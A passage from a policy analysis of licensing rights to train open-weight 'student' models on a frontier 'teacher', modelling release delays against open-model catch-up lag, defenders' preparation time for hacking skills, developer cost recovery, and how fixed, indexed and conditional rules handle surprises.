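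If the delay is between g − s and g, the teacher is still the best one available when the buyer starts, but other open-weight models catch up before the student is finished. The licence then mainly changes who supplies the ability. After g months, a buyer could learn from an equally good free teacher instead.

### General ability

Epoch AI's average lag for general ability in 2026 was four months. Two months is an optimistic training time for a buyer that already has a good base model and knows when the rights will begin. With g = 4 and s = 2, the delay has these effects:

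| Release delay | Student appears | Effect on what anyone can download |
|---|---|---|
| None | Month 2 | The teacher's level of ability arrives two months sooner |
| 1 month | Month 3 | It arrives one month sooner |
| 2 months | Month 4 | None, because another open-weight model arrives at the same time |
| 3 months | Month 5 | None, because another model arrived a month earlier |
| 4 months | Month 6 | None, and a free teacher would have been as good from the start |

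Only a delay of less than two months adds anything new, but a three-month delay might still help a company that won't use Chinese models. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was about six months behind closed models. A student model that appeared in month 5 would therefore come after comparable Chinese models but about a month before an American one. That could be enough to address the dependence on China that worries Sequoia Capital.

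These results depend on three uncertain numbers. An earlier estimate from Epoch AI put the average lag at three months, and private tests suggest up to ten. Training is more likely to take three months, or at least six if no base model is ready. The student may also end up two months behind its teacher. If we call this shortfall d, the second condition becomes T + s + d < g.

| Catch-up lag (g) | Training time (s) | Shortfall (d) | The student adds something new if the delay is |
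|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 months | None | Under 1 month |
| 4 months | 2 months | None | Under 2 months |
| 4 months | 3 months | None | Under 1 month |
| 4 months | 3 months | 2 months | Never |
| 6 months | 3 months | 2 months | Under 1 month |
| 10 months | 3 months | 2 months | Under 5 months |
| 10 months | 6 months | 2 months | Under 2 months |

With the most realistic training time and shortfall, a licence adds nothing to general ability unless the lag is longer than five months. Training rights are therefore nearly worthless for this purpose if public benchmarks are right about the lag, but could be useful for several months if private ones are.

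By the same arithmetic, if a student takes three months to train and ends up two months behind its teacher in capability, a buyer who gets training rights on the first day does as much for open-weight users as a developer that publishes the teacher's weights in month 5. A government that wanted open American models quickly would get more from a schedule like the Manhattan Institute's, though the developer would give up much more.

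### Hacking skills

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated the lag in hacking skills at six to seven months. Well-staffed organisations may need about six months after a new model appears to find and fix flaws in their software. That figure is a rough guess based on disclosure deadlines.

A shortfall also gives defenders extra time. If a student is two months behind its teacher, closed models reached the student's abilities two months before the teacher did, so defenders could start preparing for them then. The defenders' condition becomes T + s + d ≥ a.

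| g | s | d | To add something new, T must be | To give defenders 6 months, T must be | Delays that do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0 | Under 4 | At least 4 | None |
| 7 | 2 | 0 | Under 5 | At least 4 | 4 to just under 5 months |
| 7 | 3 | 0 | Under 4 | At least 3 | 3 to just under 4 months |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | Under 2 | At least 1 | 1 to just under 2 months |
| 7 | 6 | 0 | Under 1 | 0 or more | Less than 1 month |
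| 7 | 6 | 2 | Never possible | 0 or more | None |

In every row of this table where a suitable delay exists, the range is one month wide. Its width is g − a, here 7 − 6, unless the lower end would fall below zero. Faster training moves the range later but doesn't widen it. A safe delay can bring forward an open hacking model by at most g − a, which is also one month. If the lag is six months, or defenders need seven, there is no gain.

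A regulator would have to set a delay within this narrow range without knowing how fast the buyers are. Suppose it expects them to take three months and lose two, so it sets a delay of one month. If one buyer needs only two months and matches the teacher, its student appears in month 3, and defenders have half the time they needed. Suppose instead that the regulator plans for the fast buyer and sets a delay of four and a half months. If every buyer is slow, the public loses at most a month of earlier access. For hacking skills, planning for the fastest buyer is much safer.

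A licence could avoid some of this guesswork by setting a separate date for publishing the student's weights. For example, a vetted buyer could start training in month 1 and use the student privately, but publish it no earlier than month 6. That date would protect defenders however quickly the buyer trained. A bank's security team could have a specialised tool months before attackers could download it. The main risk is that somebody could leak the teacher's answers, because the buyer would hold them for longer before publication.

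For makers of medical devices and governments preparing for biological attacks, *a* is much larger than *g*. Even a permanent ban on training wouldn't give them enough time, because other open-weight models would arrive first. A licence can still avoid making their position worse if no student with the dangerous skill appears before month *g*.

### Adding the developer's costs

The developer's recovery period works much like adaptation time. In the earlier worked example, a model that cost $1 billion broke even if there were no licensed students for about 3.6 months, and one that cost $1.3 billion needed about 7.7 months. If the developer needs r months without students to break even, then T + s ≥ r must hold.

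With a four-month lag and two months of training, the cheaper model needs a delay of at least 1.6 months, but the student adds something new only if the delay is under two months. That leaves a window of about twelve days. A shortfall of two months would leave no suitable delay. The more expensive model can't break even in time because it would take 7.7 months, which is longer than the lag.

Leaving the shortfall aside, one delay can satisfy open-weight users, defenders and the developer only if a and r are both smaller than g. When r is the obstacle, licence fees can help, because a buyer who pays enough can start earlier and the developer still recovers its costs. Money is less useful when a is the obstacle. It could pay for more people to repair software, but the developer would have to spend it before the student appeared, and places such as hospitals would still have to install the fixes.

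If no delay satisfies everyone, somebody has to choose one. For translation or ordinary office work, there is little danger to prepare for, so the choice is between the developer's income and cheaper models for everyone else. The case for waiting is much stronger for hacking, because a shorter delay might bring open access only a month or so sooner and could lead to a wave of attacks on software that nobody has repaired yet.

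### The lag changes with the rules

So far g has been a fixed number. If distillation helps open-weight developers as much as Anthropic believes, stopping it would lengthen the lag and leave more room for a licence.

If unauthorised training saves the leading open-weight developers one to three months, the range that seems plausible for Kimi K3, perfect enforcement would raise their lag from four months to between five and seven. With three months of training and a two-month shortfall, the longest useful delay would then be between zero and two months, whereas with a four-month lag no delay is useful. Enforcement and licensing are therefore more compatible than they first appear, because blocking unauthorised training also makes a developer's training rights more valuable.

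If a delay of T months is not enforced, a licensed buyer who waits will finish T months after an equally fast distiller who ignores it. The buyer can catch up only with better training material. If reasoning traces cut the buyer's combined training time and shortfall to three months, while distillers who see only answers need five, the buyer will still finish first with any delay under two months.

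Licensed students also change the lag. Suppose open-weight models would take seven months to catch up without a licence, students take two months to make and lose no capability, and a regulator sets the delay at half the latest measured lag. The first delay is 3.5 months. Students then appear after 5.5 months, which becomes the new measured lag and reduces the next delay to 2.75 months. The lag then falls to 4.75 months and the delay to about 2.4. With further updates, the lag approaches four months and the delay approaches two.

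At that point, students are appearing three months sooner than open-weight models would have appeared on their own, and defenders have lost those three months. The regulator could leave licensed students out of the measurement, but other developers will have trained on those students, and nobody can say exactly how much slower those developers would have been without them.

### Fixed, indexed and conditional rules

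A set number of months can soon become wrong because the lag changes. Fixed, indexed and conditional rules differ most clearly when something unexpected happens.

| Event | Fixed rule | Indexed rule | Conditional rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A strong open-weight model appears early | Buyers keep waiting for a teacher that a free model has matched | The delay ends early | Buyers keep waiting, unless the test takes existing models into account |
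| The developer keeps its best model internal | The wait never starts | The model has no public score to compare | Outsiders can't test the model |
| The model fails a safety test | Rights begin on the date anyway | Rights begin when open-weight models catch up | Rights wait for a pass, perhaps forever |

#### A sudden open-weight release

Kimi K3, whose weights were due on 27 July 2026, was about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which came out on 5 February. A fixed six-month delay on Opus 4.6 would have ended on 5 August, so an indexed rule would have let buyers train on it only nine days sooner. Compared with a fixed one-year delay, an indexed rule would have let them start more than six months sooner.

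The trigger should be the publication of the weights. According to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them. Until other companies could host the model, it was a poor substitute for a licensed teacher.

The simplest indexed rule, which starts training rights when an open-weight model matches the teacher, makes T equal to g, so the student will always appear s months too late to add anything new. To prevent that, the rule would have to open training while the best open-weight model was still behind the teacher by about as much as it would gain during the student's training.

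Current tests can't reliably measure two months of progress. At the rate OpenAI's models have been improving, that is about 2.3 points on Epoch's general index, where single scores are uncertain by several points. If a rule allowed training to start once the measured difference reached 2.3 points, training could start months early or late by chance.

The index therefore works better as an upper limit on a fixed delay than as a replacement for it. Others could start training on the teacher's outputs after a set number of months or as soon as an open-weight model clearly matches the teacher, whichever comes first. For a dangerous skill, that match corresponds to the lower limit in Goodman and colleagues' test for computer exports. Each skill needs its own comparison, so that a match in coding doesn't end the delay for biology.

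#### A model that stays inside the company

According to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell. Their employees are debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. Some people think a solution is to sell products for business, science or mathematics and keep the most capable models internal.

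None of the rules works well then. A law could start the delay when the developer finishes training, but that would eventually force the company to license a model it considered too dangerous to sell. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". That is a good reason for letting outsiders inspect such models, but not for letting competitors train on them.

If the company sells a mathematics product based on the internal model, buyers could get the right to train on the product's answers. Their models would learn some mathematics and little else. Meanwhile, the company could use the full model to train its own next product, and that advantage would have no end date.

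A short delay could make developers more likely to keep a model to themselves and sell smaller ones distilled from it, because they would expect to earn less from releasing it. In the earlier example, a developer lost $576 million of a possible $1.5 billion when training rights began on the day of release. Voluntary licences avoid this problem because the developer can refuse to sell, but a requirement attached to government contracts would not avoid it.

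Keeping a model internal before release also shortens the measured lag. Suppose a developer finishes a model in January, and open-weight developers will reach the same level the following January whatever it does. The lag is eleven months if it releases the model in February and four if it waits until September. If training a student takes two months, a student of the February release adds something new only if the delay is under nine months, and a student of the September release only if the delay is under two. A single fixed delay can't suit both releases. The indexed upper limit handles them better because it depends on what the model can do rather than when it was released.

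#### A failed safety test

A conditional rule needs one provision for when a model fails a test and another for when nobody finishes the test. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) analysed a proposed framework under which CAISI would have to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute concludes that the requirement would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every new model.

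Under the opposite default, training would stay forbidden until the test was complete, so an understaffed agency could extend every delay without deciding to.

Developers usually want a new model to pass testing so that they can sell it. Training rights may also give them a reason to want it to fail, or to take their time answering the testers' questions, because they would have to let rivals train on the model. Someone independent would therefore have to run the test, with a deadline for the developer to provide access.

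Someone would also have to test the buyer's finished student model before publication. The White House's voluntary testing framework would be little help. Fortune (2026) reports that the framework appears to leave out open-weight models, and that a person familiar with the government's briefing said officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

A failed test should lead to the narrowest possible restriction. For example, a student model that is too good at hacking could stay private while other buyers continued training on unrelated subjects. Like the strictest American limits on satellite images, the restriction could expire after a few months unless the testers published new evidence.

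In AI Frontiers, Ben Brooks warns of a "regulatory cliff" when rules exempt weaker models and impose uncertain duties on any model above a threshold. This matters for how high to set the pass mark, because a buyer might deliberately make a worse student to stay below it. Publishing the test, the pass mark and the date of the next attempt would reduce that temptation, though parts of a hacking or biology test would probably have to stay secret.

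### When the delay starts

A six-month delay is ambiguous unless its start date is defined. Suppose a developer gives a few security partners access to a model on 1 January, sells it to selected companies as a "preview" from 1 March, and opens it to everyone on 1 June. The delay could end on 1 July, 1 September or 1 December, depending on which of these dates it is counted from. The earliest and latest end dates are five months apart, while the range of suitable delays for hacking was at most one month wide.

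A developer that doesn't want competitors to train on its model would want the delay to start as late as possible. If the delay started at "general availability", the developer could sell the model widely while still calling it a preview. Gmail kept its "beta" label for more than five years while millions of people used it. Starting the delay at the first sale to anyone outside the company would make the label irrelevant.

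Defenders' preparation time should be counted from when a broad group of them, including the maintainers of widely used open-source programs, can use the model on their own software. Some developers would prefer to start the count earlier. A company that wants to sell training rights quickly could give one friendly bank access in January and claim in July that defenders had had six months to prepare, even though only the bank had.

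Recovering costs and preparing defences begin at different times, so each period needs its own starting date. In the example, the first sale was on 1 March and broad access began on 1 June. If the developer needs four months from the first sale and defenders need six months from broad access, the developer's period would end on 1 July and the defenders' on 1 December. Buyers could start training on ordinary subjects in July, but could not publish a student with strong hacking skills until December.

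The government can also change these dates. CNBC reported in July 2026 that the Trump administration had begun to decide which companies got the newest models first (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases. When a developer has to limit its first customers at the government's request, it loses expected sales and most defenders have to wait.

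When a model is withdrawn, as Claude Fable 5 was for 19 days, the indexed upper limit should keep running even if the other count is paused. Pausing both would be fair, but open-weight developers keep working during a withdrawal, so each day of the pause shortens the time between the student's arrival and the day free models catch up. If g is only four months, 19 days is a large part of that time.

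A developer could also use updates to postpone training rights. It could release version 5 on 1 January with a six-month delay, then replace it on 1 June with a slightly changed version 5.1 and restart the delay. Another small update in November would postpone the rights into the following year. If the developer also retired each old version, buyers might never get a model they could use as a teacher.

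A contract could count the delay from the first version unless independent tests showed a clear improvement in the new one. Buyers of version 5 could then start training on 1 July as planned, using saved answers if the developer had already retired that version.
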